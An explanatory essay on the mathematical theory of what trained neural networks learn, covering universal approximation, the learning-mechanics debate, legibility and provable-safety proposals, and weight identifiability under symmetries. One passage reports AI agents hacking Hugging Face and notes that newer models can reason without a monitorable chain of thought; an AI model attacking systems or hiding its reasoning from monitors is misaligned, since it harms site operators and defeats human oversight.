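# A mathematical theory of what trained neural networks have learned

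## What does it mean to ask what a trained network has learned?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its builders choose the general form of the function and collect examples of the behaviour they want. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit the examples. Trained networks can now classify photographs, play Go and write computer programs. But nobody wrote down the particular function that each one computes, so anyone who wants to know what that function is has to study the network after training.

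Someone who asks what a trained network has learned may want to know its input-output function, the mechanism that computes this function, or how the network represents its inputs during the computation. These are distinct even in a network with two units, as an example below shows.

### Networks and training

The usual notation for a network is f(x; θ). Here x is the input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and θ (theta) stands for all the weights together. A layer of the network takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and puts each result through a simple nonlinear function, the activation function. The standard choice today is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With one such layer between input and output (a "hidden" layer),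 the whole network is

f(x; θ) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and b₁ and b₂ are the added constants, which also belong to θ. Each position in the hidden layer is a unit, or neuron, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. Deeper networks repeat the step, each layer working on the activations of the layer before.

Without the nonlinearity, a hundred layers could do no more than one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that two layers would then compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), and this is again a single weighted sum.

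Language models fit the same notation, with more elaborate layers. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, usually fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector (Halverson, 2026, *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*). It then outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

Training needs a dataset of inputs x with desired outputs y, and a loss, which is a single number measuring how badly the network's outputs miss the desired ones. A common loss is the average of (f(x; θ) − y)² over the dataset. The weights start at random values. Gradient descent then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

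new θ = old θ − η · (gradient of the loss at old θ),

with η, the learning rate, setting the size of the step. Take the smallest possible case, a function wx with one weight w and one example, x = 1 and y = 2. The loss is (w − 2)². Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1, the first step takes w to 0.4 and the next to 0.72, and the steps shrink as w closes in on 2. Large networks go through the same procedure with billions of weights at once. When it stops, the weights are fixed and f(x; θ) is a definite map from inputs to outputs. That map is the learned function.

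Builders train a network to a low loss on the training data because they want a low loss on new inputs from the same source. They cannot measure the loss on new inputs directly, so they estimate it on test data, which are examples kept out of training. Good performance on test data is called generalisation, and why networks achieve it so often is a separate puzzle.

### Function, mechanism and representation

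The learned function is everything an observer could find out by running the network on every possible input, without looking inside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inside of networks, calls work at this level "behavioural". In practice, such work covers only a finite set of test inputs. The mechanism is the series of internal steps that turns an input into an output. Researchers who look for it call their field mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The representation of an input at some layer is the list of activations that the input produces there. Comparing these lists shows which inputs the network treats as similar at that layer, but not how later layers use that similarity.

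The absolute value |x| makes a good specimen, because a network with two hidden units computes it exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The two units produce 3 and 0 when x is 3, and 0 and 3 when x is −3, so the sum is 3 in both cases. Halving the weight into the first unit and doubling the weight out of it gives 2·ReLU(x/2) + ReLU(−x). Since ReLU(x/2) is always half of ReLU(x), this doesn't change the output for any x.

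| Network | Weights in | Weights out | Activations at x = 3 | Activations at x = −3 | Output at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| 2·ReLU(x/2) + ReLU(−x) | 1/2, −1 | 2, 1 | 1.5, 0 | 0, 3 | 3 |

So the two networks compute the same function with different weights. They also represent the inputs differently. In the original network, 3 and −3 are equally far from (0, 0), the point that represents zero, while in the rescaled network 3 is half as far from it as −3. Any positive number would work in place of 2, so infinitely many settings of the weights compute |x|, and rescaling is one of several such symmetries.

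Most people would probably say the two networks use the same mechanism, since both pass positive inputs through one unit and sign-flipped negative inputs through the other, then add. A calculator that squared x and took the positive root would compute the same function by a plainly different mechanism. There is no agreed rule for cases between these two easy ones. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and "same mechanism" can hardly be defined more precisely than "mechanism".

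The mathematics of representations is further along, at least in simple networks. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, for which they could write down every setting of the weights that solves a task as well as possible. One of their tasks links items to positions in a hierarchy, like a family tree. They picked a perfect solution in which the hidden representations of the items, drawn as points, form the shape of an elephant. The network still gives the right answers, though the elephant has nothing to do with the hierarchy. They chose those weights on purpose, so the example shows only that such a solution exists. When they instead required the weights to be as small as possible overall, the training data alone determined how similar any two representations were. A representation can therefore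 carry real information about the task, but only under conditions that researchers have to state and check.

Inferring that two networks' representations differ because their outputs differ is a little safer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, notes that if two networks differ in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer explains the whole difference.

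### Why printing the weights does not help

Oddly, nothing about a network is hidden from the people who own it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient. They attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity rather than opacity. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, all of its millions of weights can be inspected, but no one they know can say how it tells a cat from a dog.

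A printout of the weights determines the function, the mechanism and the representations, because anyone could feed in an input and carry out the arithmetic. But the only way to learn from it what the network does on an input is to do that calculation. The printout lists every multiplication, but not which of them work together or for what purpose. We can use it to compute the activations for an image of a cat, but it doesn't show what they represent. Comparing printouts can also mislead. The two networks for |x| have four weights each and differ in two of them, so a reader who went by the weights would report a difference that doesn't affect the output for any input.

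Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a useful description would be an intermediate language between the training code and the raw weights, in which a person could write a network for image recognition or Go without training it. This standard is demanding, but it rules out vague descriptions, because anyone who claims to know what a network has learned should be able to rebuild it from that knowledge. It also requires a definition of when the rebuilt network matches the original.

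### What it means for two models to agree

Call the original f and the second model g. The weakest standard is agreement on the training points, where g(x) = f(x) for every x in the training data. Next comes agreement on average. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, a study of replacing complicated models with simpler ones, defines the error of g as

error = probability that g(x) ≠ f(x), with x drawn at random from a distribution D.

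This suits models that output labels such as "cat" or "dog". When the outputs are continuous numbers, a copy that is off by a millionth on every input would count as wrong on every input, so the average squared difference makes more sense. The strongest standard is agreement on every input, or at least a guarantee that the largest gap between f and g on any input is tiny. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, describes both the average and the largest-gap measures and says the choice depends on the application. All three standards compare g with f rather than with the correct answers, so a perfect copy reproduces f's mistakes.

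Agreement on every input implies the weaker kinds. The implications do not run the other way, and a network with two hidden units is enough to show it. Let f be |x| again, and let

g(x) = 1 + ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1).

This g equals |x| when x is at least 1 or at most −1, and equals 1 in between. If the training points are −2, −1, 1 and 2, f and g agree on all of them. If inputs in use are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the error is one half, because f and g differ on half of that range. If inputs only fall between 1 and 2, the error is zero, even though the two models differ by 1 at x = 0. A figure for average agreement therefore means little unless the input distribution is specified, and it can stop being true when that distribution changes, which is called distribution shift.

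Fitting a finite set of points is easy in general, so g is not a special case. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that for any n distinct inputs and any n target values, some network with one hidden layer of n units hits every target exactly. (Their units use S-shaped or step-like functions that run from 0 to 1, instead of ReLU.) Applied to n + 1 inputs, the same theorem gives a network with n + 1 units that keeps all the old values and takes any chosen value at the new point. The training points alone therefore place no constraint on what a network does anywhere else.

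Testing also cannot establish agreement on every input, except in toy problems. With black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or roughly 10²³⁶. Tests can estimate average agreement under a stated distribution, but any stronger claim requires a proof.

### Universal approximation

The best-known theorems about neural networks concern which functions they could compute. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, in the same year, proved versions of the same result. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance ε > 0, some network with a single hidden layer stays within ε of that function at every point of the region. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*,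 extended the result to activation functions that are not polynomials, including ReLU.

Halverson sketches the idea behind the theorem using an S-shaped activation function, which becomes nearly a step when its input weight is very large. One step up followed by one step down makes a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve. Zhao calculates that the plain staircase version needs about ρ/ε steps to approximate, to within ε, a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds ρ. For a slope of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 100 steps. With ten inputs, a grid that fine has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, cells. Better constructions exist for functions with suitable structure, but the general theorem puts no useful limit on the size of the network.

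The theorem also leaves open which function training will find. It proves that good weights exist, but gradient descent may never reach them. Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure in practice must come from too few hidden units, the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target, or "inadequate learning". Much of what theorists now want to explain falls under inadequate learning. A network is stable if a tiny change to its input does not cause a large change in its output. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that there are problems for which accurate and stable networks exist, but standard training methods produce unstable ones.

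Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks* called the 1989 result "fairly intuitive and not so useful". That is about right for an engineer, but the theorem is useful, if discouraging, to anyone asking what a particular network has learned. A large enough network could have approximated almost any function on its region, so knowing only that it is a neural network rules out almost nothing. Whatever singles out the learned function has to come from the data, the training procedure and the finite architecture.

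## Why do researchers want a mathematical theory of learned functions, and what do sceptics say?

Engineers can specify a network's architecture, data, loss and learning rule, but they have no general way to work out what the trained network will do. *Learning mechanics*, the AI company Imbue's April 2026 announcement of new theoretical work, says engineers train networks "largely by intuition, folklore, trial and error". Several researchers have called for mathematics to fill this gap. Some want laws that predict how training goes on average, while others want a description of what a particular network has learned that is good enough to check the network or rebuild it. A theory could achieve one of these goals without the other, and some of the objections apply to only one.

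### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues, fourteen researchers in all, make the fullest case for laws of training. They believe that a scientific theory of deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) has begun to emerge and that it will resemble physics. They call this theory "learning mechanics". During training, gradients move the weights through the space of possible weights until the loss stops falling, much as forces in mechanics move objects through space.

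Proponents offer five kinds of evidence. Theorists have solved some simplified networks exactly. In a network without nonlinearities, for example, they can show that training picks up the strongest patterns linking inputs to outputs before the weaker ones. Other networks become easier to analyse when the number of units per layer goes to infinity, much as the gas laws follow from assuming an unlimited number of particles. Some measurements obey simple formulas, even in very large models. For example, the test loss falls as a power of computation. If the exponent were 0.05, ten times the computation would cut the loss by about 11%. Nobody can yet reliably predict the exponent from the data and the architecture.

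The work on hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose for training, has the clearest practical use. Normally the best learning rate shrinks as a network gets wider. A recipe called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, rescales the initial weights and the learning rate so that the internal features keep changing during training however wide the network is. The best learning rate then stays nearly constant, so engineers can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Finally, networks with different architectures often end up alike. For example, two such image generators can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

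Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to have seven qualities. It should be fundamental, starting from the equations of training and not from convenient assumptions about the result. It should be mathematical and predictive, so that simple, repeatable experiments can check its numbers. It should also be comprehensive, covering the training process, the representations and the final weights in one picture, and intuitive, with simple insight counting for more than technical difficulty. To be useful, it should reduce the trial and error in choosing hyperparameters, help people design datasets and give safety research a firmer base. Finally, it should be humble, meaning explicit about where it stops working, and they expect it to fail for many small or hand-built networks.

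None of the seven requires a description from which someone could rebuild a given network. Simon and colleagues say they don't want a theory that describes everything, since a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology. They answer the objection that only high-level behaviour matters by saying that researchers will probably need all three levels.

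Two of their ten open problems concern the learned function more directly. One is to define a feature. Interpretability researchers tend to assume that features correspond to directions in the space of activations, that they sit in identifiable parts of the network, that each one matters for only a small fraction of inputs, and that networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold. The other problem is to say in what sense large models trained in different ways learn similar representations. A precise answer would give theorists confidence that results for one model carry over to others. But the available measures of similarity compare different aspects of the representations, so whether two models look alike can depend on which measure researchers use.

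### Legible networks

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks mathematicians for something closer to a theory of individual networks. Levine calls an AI system legible to the extent that researchers and engineers can understand how it represents concepts internally. Two systems with the same input-output behaviour can differ in legibility, so legibility depends on a system's mechanism and representations, not only on the function it computes. Levine therefore wants mathematicians to study existing networks and also to design training methods that produce more legible networks for the same task.

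People who monitor language models rely heavily on the chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. When AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026, the investigators worked from transcripts of this kind. But newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. Levine also worries that if a trading bot outperforms human traders, firms will use it even though its makers can't say what makes it profitable, and firms that refuse will lose out to those that use it.

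Testing can miss a network's failures, as Levine illustrates with an imaginary tool for proving inequalities. The tool passes its tests because the test examples reuse the same forms and substitutions as the training examples. It fails when a mathematician gives it a case with a zero denominator, which was rare in training. More generally, two networks can reach the same low loss by different algorithms and behave differently on inputs unlike any they were trained on. Levine argues that we need to know a network's algorithm to predict what it will do on such inputs.

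Levine turns this into problems that a mathematician could start on. For example, networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which makes the features harder to read. One could ask how low the loss of a small network, with features chosen in advance by the experimenter, can go if no two directions may overlap by more than a fixed amount. The answer would show how much performance must be given up to make the features easier to read, at least for that toy network.

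Grindrod (2026), of Oxford's Mathematical Institute, makes a broader appeal in *How and why mathematics will both underpin and lead the next generation*. Grindrod treats interpretability and robustness as mathematical properties that people can analyse and prove, and argues that engineers should design systems with these guarantees instead of adding the mathematics afterwards. The article is mostly a case for investing in British mathematics, though, and contains much less than Levine's about how to get such guarantees.

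### Programs with proofs

An older proposal goes further and would replace the network. *Provably safe systems*, by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023), proposed that researchers use mechanistic interpretability to find out what a network has learned and distil it into a formal representation, such as a program. They would then prove that the program meets requirements that people have specified, and a machine would check the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to do much of this work and argued that no other path could guarantee safe control of very capable AI.

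A mathematical theory appeals to researchers because a proof can cover every input, which testing cannot. People can also trust a proof without following it, because a program can check it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) says this checker takes only 300 lines of Python. By then he was promoting "vericoding", in which a neural network writes a program together with a proof, and people run the program instead of the network. Vericoding's success rates in November 2025 were 82% in Dafny (a programming language designed for verification), 44% in Rust (a general-purpose language) and 27% in Lean (a language for formal proofs).

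Those figures measure how often a model can write a program that meets a given specification, not how much of a trained network's knowledge anyone can extract. Tegmark conjectures that the extractable share grows as networks become more intelligent, but that claim needs its own evidence. A proof also needs a formal statement of what is to be proved. Engineers can write one for a messaging app, and Tegmark's team is working on a verified version of Signal. For an image classifier, someone could prove that a slight change in brightness never changes the answer, but proving that it recognises cats would require a formal definition of a cat.

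### What rebuilding tests

Legibility and proof both depend on a correct description of the network, and a wrong description can sound reasonable. For example, the earlier network g matches |x| everywhere except between −1 and 1. An observer who tries only inputs outside that interval might report that g measures distance from zero, which fits all the evidence they have. Building a new network from the description makes the description testable. In this case the new network will compute |x|, and comparing it with g at x = 0 will expose the mistake.

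The test only finds errors on the inputs that someone compares. It also checks the function and not the mechanism, so a program that squares x and takes the square root would pass as a rebuild of |x|. The builder has to work from the description alone, because training a second network on g's outputs could produce a good match without anyone understanding g.

Engineers could verify a description that passed, or use it to build a smaller model that keeps only the parts a task needs. They might also use it to transfer a skill to another system, which is difficult at present. Lillicrap and Kording point out that the weights of a working network are not very useful beyond the exact task it already performs.

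Researchers also want a theory for scientific reasons. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had thermodynamics, and Simon and colleagues hope that neural networks will lead to a similar discovery about learning. If the structure inside networks mostly reflects the structure of their data, studying a language model may also be a way to study human language. Simon and colleagues also argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

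### Is there a compact description to find?

Lillicrap and Kording make the most serious argument against the idea that networks can be rebuilt from descriptions. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. Go players have many maxims, but however many a person learns, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better. They estimate that Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each, so a rule that eliminates half of them still leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹.

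Sceptics think that knowledge of the everyday world is like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No short principle generates these facts. The code that trains a network can be short because the complexity comes from the data, but the trained network has to contain that complexity.

Lillicrap and Kording's evidence from actual networks is weaker. By 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. At 500 numbers to a page, those would fill a 200-page book, and nobody could understand the network by reading it. But this figure reflects the compression methods available at the time, and doesn't prove that no shorter description exists. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that researchers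 look for such a proof, and they allow that understanding may turn out to be possible.

A description also doesn't have to be short to pass the rebuilding test. An encyclopaedia is long, but a reader can check one entry without reading the others. It is an open question whether a network's knowledge divides up in this way. Simon and colleagues want to formalise two assumptions, among others, that roughly amount to the claim that it does (that features have a location, and that complicated computations consist of simpler ones). Many theorists also believe that training favours simple functions, which would help, though they haven't agreed on what "simple" should mean.

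Lillicrap and Kording also criticise the comparison with gases that learning mechanics relies on. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and past events soon stop affecting them. Brain cells may each be unique and still be affected by events as far back as birth, and the units of a trained network seem more like brain cells than atoms. The test loss falls in a regular way, which shows that some averages over networks do obey simple laws. But the test loss can't be used to work out what a network has learned about a particular subject, such as balloons.

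Their view appears to conflict with Tegmark's conjecture. They expect broadly capable systems to be harder to compress than specialised ones, while Tegmark expects the extractable share of a network's knowledge to grow with its intelligence. Both could be right if more capable networks have more knowledge in total and a larger share of it can be extracted. Researchers could test this by rebuilding increasingly capable networks as programs and measuring how much of each network's behaviour its program reproduces.

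Simon and colleagues concede a related point, though I think the concession is less serious than it sounds. They invite readers to write down a function that tells cats from dogs using pixel values, and remark that people invented deep learning because this is hard. They therefore leave questions of meaning to mechanistic interpretability. That field has split into an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which wants targeted fixes.

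 Writing such a function from nothing is a different task from extracting one out of a network that already computes it.

### Has the mathematics earned its credit?

Researchers have looked for a theory of machine learning for decades, and many have given up. LawrenceC, in *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of this loss of faith to a paper from about ten years ago by Zhang and colleagues, who showed that ordinary networks can fit random labels. Simon and colleagues reply that the practical success of deep learning is recent, that it has produced many new phenomena to explain, and that physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have since joined the search. They add that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. They admit that theory is far from explaining large language models, but argue that theories of single components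 can be useful well before anyone explains the whole.

In *Quick Paper Review*, written soon after the learning mechanics paper appeared, LawrenceC complains that the research has mostly led to more research of the same kind, which explains facts that were already known. LawrenceC treats μP as an exception, but argues that engineers could have found it by experiment or with a simple toy model. The review's most important objection for learned functions is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that any particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a network. This seems right. Simon and colleagues leave that job to mechanistic interpretability, which they hope to give better foundations.

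In the comments, one reader argued that the mathematics is now so sophisticated that its failure to connect with the leading language models suggests a theory of data is missing. LawrenceC replied that theorists had sophisticated mathematics in 2016 too, and asked why the newer work should get extra credit for showing that an approach people had already abandoned still doesn't work. The random-label result had already shown that any explanation of generalisation must refer to what the networks are learning. Simple models of overlapping features had been more useful with less mathematics, since at least one leading AI company uses tools developed from them.

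Three days after the review, LawrenceC partly retracted it in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. LawrenceC had thought of μP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but learned from further reading that Yang had built on earlier work in mean-field theory, which replaces the interactions of many units with their average effect. So at least one tradition in the field had made cumulative progress, and experiments had confirmed its predictions. LawrenceC still considers the strong claim "far from established". That claim is for a theory that explains why networks with more weights than they need generalise, why particular architectures work, and which features networks learn.

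Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs a theory of data, alongside a theory of how networks learn from data. The no-free-lunch theorem supports both points. It shows that no single learning strategy can generalise on completely arbitrary data, so the success of networks must depend on some structure in their data. But it must also depend on the learner, since, as LawrenceC remarks, a rock doesn't generalise however much data it gets. The commenter gave a good example of how far the field is from a theory of data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it isn't clear how anyone could establish this from the tasks' loss functions alone.

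### Will AI do the work first?

Simon and colleagues also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They reply that theory is already useful, that AI is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly and in isolation, and that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can read. LawrenceC finds this their weakest answer, mainly because of doubts about how useful the theory is now.

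The forecast in that reply has quickly become outdated. Levine reports that in July 2026 an AI model, Fable, produced about 200 pages of open problems in one night. A second model, Sol, checked them and found a gap in a published proof about when computer programs can cooperate. Sol proposed a repair, and the proof's author, Andrew Critch, corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Levine requested the audit and Critch made the correction, but the models did a large part of the work.

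The argument from oversight still applies if AI systems find the theory. If they produce an account of themselves that no person can follow, people will have to take it on trust. Machine-checked proofs would help, because a person can trust a short checker without understanding the proof, but someone would still have to understand the statement being proved.

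## Does the function determine the weights and the mechanism?

A network's architecture and its output for every possible input don't determine its exact weights, since the two networks for |x| had different weights but computed the same function. They might still determine the weights up to symmetries, which are changes to the weights, like the one between those two networks, that leave the function unchanged. Weights are identifiable if the stated symmetries connect them to every other setting of the weights that computes the same function. Whether this holds depends on the activation function and the particular weights. Even the exact weights may not determine a single description of the mechanism.

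### Reordering and rescaling

Two neurons in the same hidden layer can swap places without changing the network's function if their weights move with them. A layer of 10 neurons has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and a network with two such layers has about 13 trillion. Reordering only relabels the parts, so nobody would count the results as different mechanisms.

ReLU networks also allow rescaling by any factor c > 0, as in the |x| example, provided a neuron's added constant scales along with its incoming weights. Because c can vary continuously, each hidden neuron makes one adjustable number redundant. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 10 neurons and one output has 151 adjustable numbers and 20 hidden neurons, so at most 131 independent small changes to the weights can affect its function. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026)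 prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two units in the input layer and each hidden layer has some weight settings that reach its corresponding maximum.

The activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, doesn't allow rescaling. But tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), so reversing the sign of everything going into and out of a neuron doesn't change the network's output. Since the neurons can also be reordered, ten tanh neurons have 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings.

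### When the function fixes the weights

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Sussmann showed in 1992 that these are the only symmetries, provided the network is minimal, meaning that no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. A network isn't minimal if, for example, one neuron has no effect on the output, or two neurons compute the same thing up to sign and could be merged. In 1994 Fefferman extended the result to deeper tanh networks. If certain coincidences don't occur among the weights, the function determines the number of layers and neurons as well as the weights, up to reordering and sign changes.

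Algebraic geometers have studied networks whose activation function is a power of t. The output is then a polynomial, and recovering the weights means solving polynomial equations. Squares leave too much freedom. For example,

x² + y² = ½(x + y)² + ½(x − y)²,

so two quite different pairs of neurons compute the same function. With cubes this particular freedom disappears, because x³ + y³ has only one expression as a combination of two cubes, apart from order and scale. Grillo and Montúfar cite recent work by Shahverdi, Usevich, Finkel and their colleagues showing that a sufficiently high power makes typical weights identifiable in deep networks too, up to reordering and rescaling.

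All these theorems assume exact knowledge of the function. If a neuron's outgoing weight is one millionth, large changes to its incoming weights can leave the output almost the same. Someone who knows the function only approximately may therefore learn almost nothing about that neuron.

### Reading the weights off the creases

A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces joined along creases. With two inputs, its graph looks like a folded sheet of paper. Each first-layer neuron switches on or off at a straight crease where its weighted sum is zero, and the position of this crease gives the neuron's incoming weights up to scale. The crease of a second-layer neuron is straight until it crosses a first-layer crease, where it bends because the first-layer neuron starts or stops contributing to the sum. The size of the bend depends on the weight between the two neurons.

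Rolnick and Kording turned this idea into an algorithm in 2020. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) restates the conditions under which the weights should be recoverable up to reordering and rescaling. The creases must cross cleanly, each flat piece must correspond to a single pattern of active and inactive neurons, and the creases of any two neurons in adjacent layers must meet somewhere.

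This version of the theorem has an exception. A crease shows where a neuron switches but not on which side it is active, and since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, reversing a neuron changes the function only by a linear term. Several reversals can cancel. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives this pair:

ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6,

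ReLU(−x − y + 2) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10.

Both networks give the same output everywhere, for example −6 at (0, 0) and −5 at (3, 0), but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. Ramakrishnan notes that the first network satisfies the conditions in Grigsby and colleagues' lemma. However, the cancellation depends on the incoming weights of the three neurons adding up to zero, so a tiny change to one of them destroys it. More generally, Ramakrishnan proves that arbitrarily close to any setting of a one-hidden-layer network there is another whose only symmetries are reordering and rescaling.

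### Hidden symmetries in deeper networks

In deeper ReLU networks, extra freedom doesn't need a coincidence. Grigsby and colleagues describe four ways it can arise:

- A neuron may never switch on. ReLU(−ReLU(x) − 1) is zero for every x, and remains zero if its weights change slightly.
- Two neurons in adjacent layers may never be active on the same input, in which case the weight between them can change without any effect.
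- A later layer may turn a whole range of activations into zero, erasing whatever earlier layers computed there.
- The activations reaching a layer may all lie in a flat slice of the available space. The next neuron's weights then matter only within that slice.

They also estimated how common such freedom is by testing 5,000 random settings of the weights for each architecture. In networks with three hidden layers and as many inputs as neurons in each hidden layer, 25% of the settings had no detectable extra freedom at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With five hidden layers, the figures were 1%, 3% and 5%. When they kept five inputs and widened only the hidden layers, the share without detectable extra freedom fell slightly instead of rising. These networks were small and untrained, and the method detects only continuous freedom, so it would miss a reversal like Ramakrishnan's.

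Grillo and Montúfar show that if the input and hidden layers have at least two units each, as in almost every architecture, there is still a region of weight space in which the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. But they also construct regions in which no neuron can be removed, yet the weights can vary continuously without changing the function. Sussmann's method of removing redundant neurons to make the weights unique therefore fails for deep ReLU networks.

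A network may not be identifiable even if every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable by itself. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) built examples in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*. They also found all the symmetries for typical weights in one class of networks with two hidden layers, which gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two such networks agree on every input.

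The function doesn't even fix the number of layers. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Both sides are 0 for negative x, rise to 1 at x = 1 and stay there, but the left side has two hidden layers and the right side has one. Zhang and Bölcskei translate networks into formulas of a logic whose truth values run from 0 to 1, with "not x" equal to 1 − x and "x or y" equal to the smaller of 1 and x + y. They prove that two ReLU networks, apart from degenerate cases, agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when finitely many applications of the logic's axioms turn one formula into the other. So ReLU networks have a complete list of symmetries, given by the algebraic rules of this logic, which allow more changes than reordering and rescaling neurons.

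### What this freedom does to representations

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) worked out how much a representation can change while the function stays fixed. They studied networks with one hidden layer, including ReLU networks. A new neuron with an outgoing weight of zero doesn't affect the output, but its activations still count as part of the representation. If its incoming weights are large enough, those activations will dominate any comparison between the representations of different inputs.

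The range of possible representations grows with the width of the network up to a limit, which for ReLU networks doesn't depend on the function. With few enough test inputs (typically no more than the number of input dimensions plus one), a wide network can match almost any chosen pattern of similarities between them, or almost its exact opposite, without changing its output on any input. This is a problem for researchers who infer what a network computes from the similarity of its activations. Requiring the smallest possible weights can restore uniqueness, as in the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied. It removes the useless neurons and, under some further conditions, leaves only one pattern of similarities.

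### When a symmetry of the function shapes the weights

Identifiability is more informative when the function has a symmetry. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the d ways of shifting d numbers around a ring. A function is invariant under the group if transforming the input never changes the output. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proved that in certain networks invariance forces the weights into a particular form.

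For cyclic shifts the proof is short. Consider one neuron with complex weights w₀, w₁, …, w_{d−1}, not all zero. Assume that the function determines these weights, once their overall size is fixed, up to multiplication by a complex number of absolute value 1. Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so if the function is invariant, the shifted weights compute the same function as the originals. By the assumption, a shift by one place must therefore multiply every weight by the same number c. The weights are then u, uc, uc², and so on, for some starting value u. After d shifts they are back where they started, so cᵈ = 1. The only such numbers are

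c = e^{2πik/d}, with k = 0, 1, …, d − 1.

The weights therefore trace a pure wave that completes k cycles around the ring. With d = 4 and k = 1, they are u, iu, −u and −iu. The neuron measures how strongly the input oscillates at that frequency. Shifting the input changes the phase of the result but not its size.

For a general finite group, each neuron's weights are matrices that form an irreducible unitary representation of the group, up to a fixed linear map. A unitary representation assigns each transformation in the group a length-preserving matrix, so that combining transformations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. The general theorem also requires that each neuron's weights, treated as a linear map, can produce every matrix of the relevant size. If the weights of different neurons are also orthonormal, together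 they form the whole Fourier transform on the group, from which one can recover a table of how its transformations combine. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of related inputs without specifying the group, and recovered the correct multiplication tables for three groups with six or eight elements.

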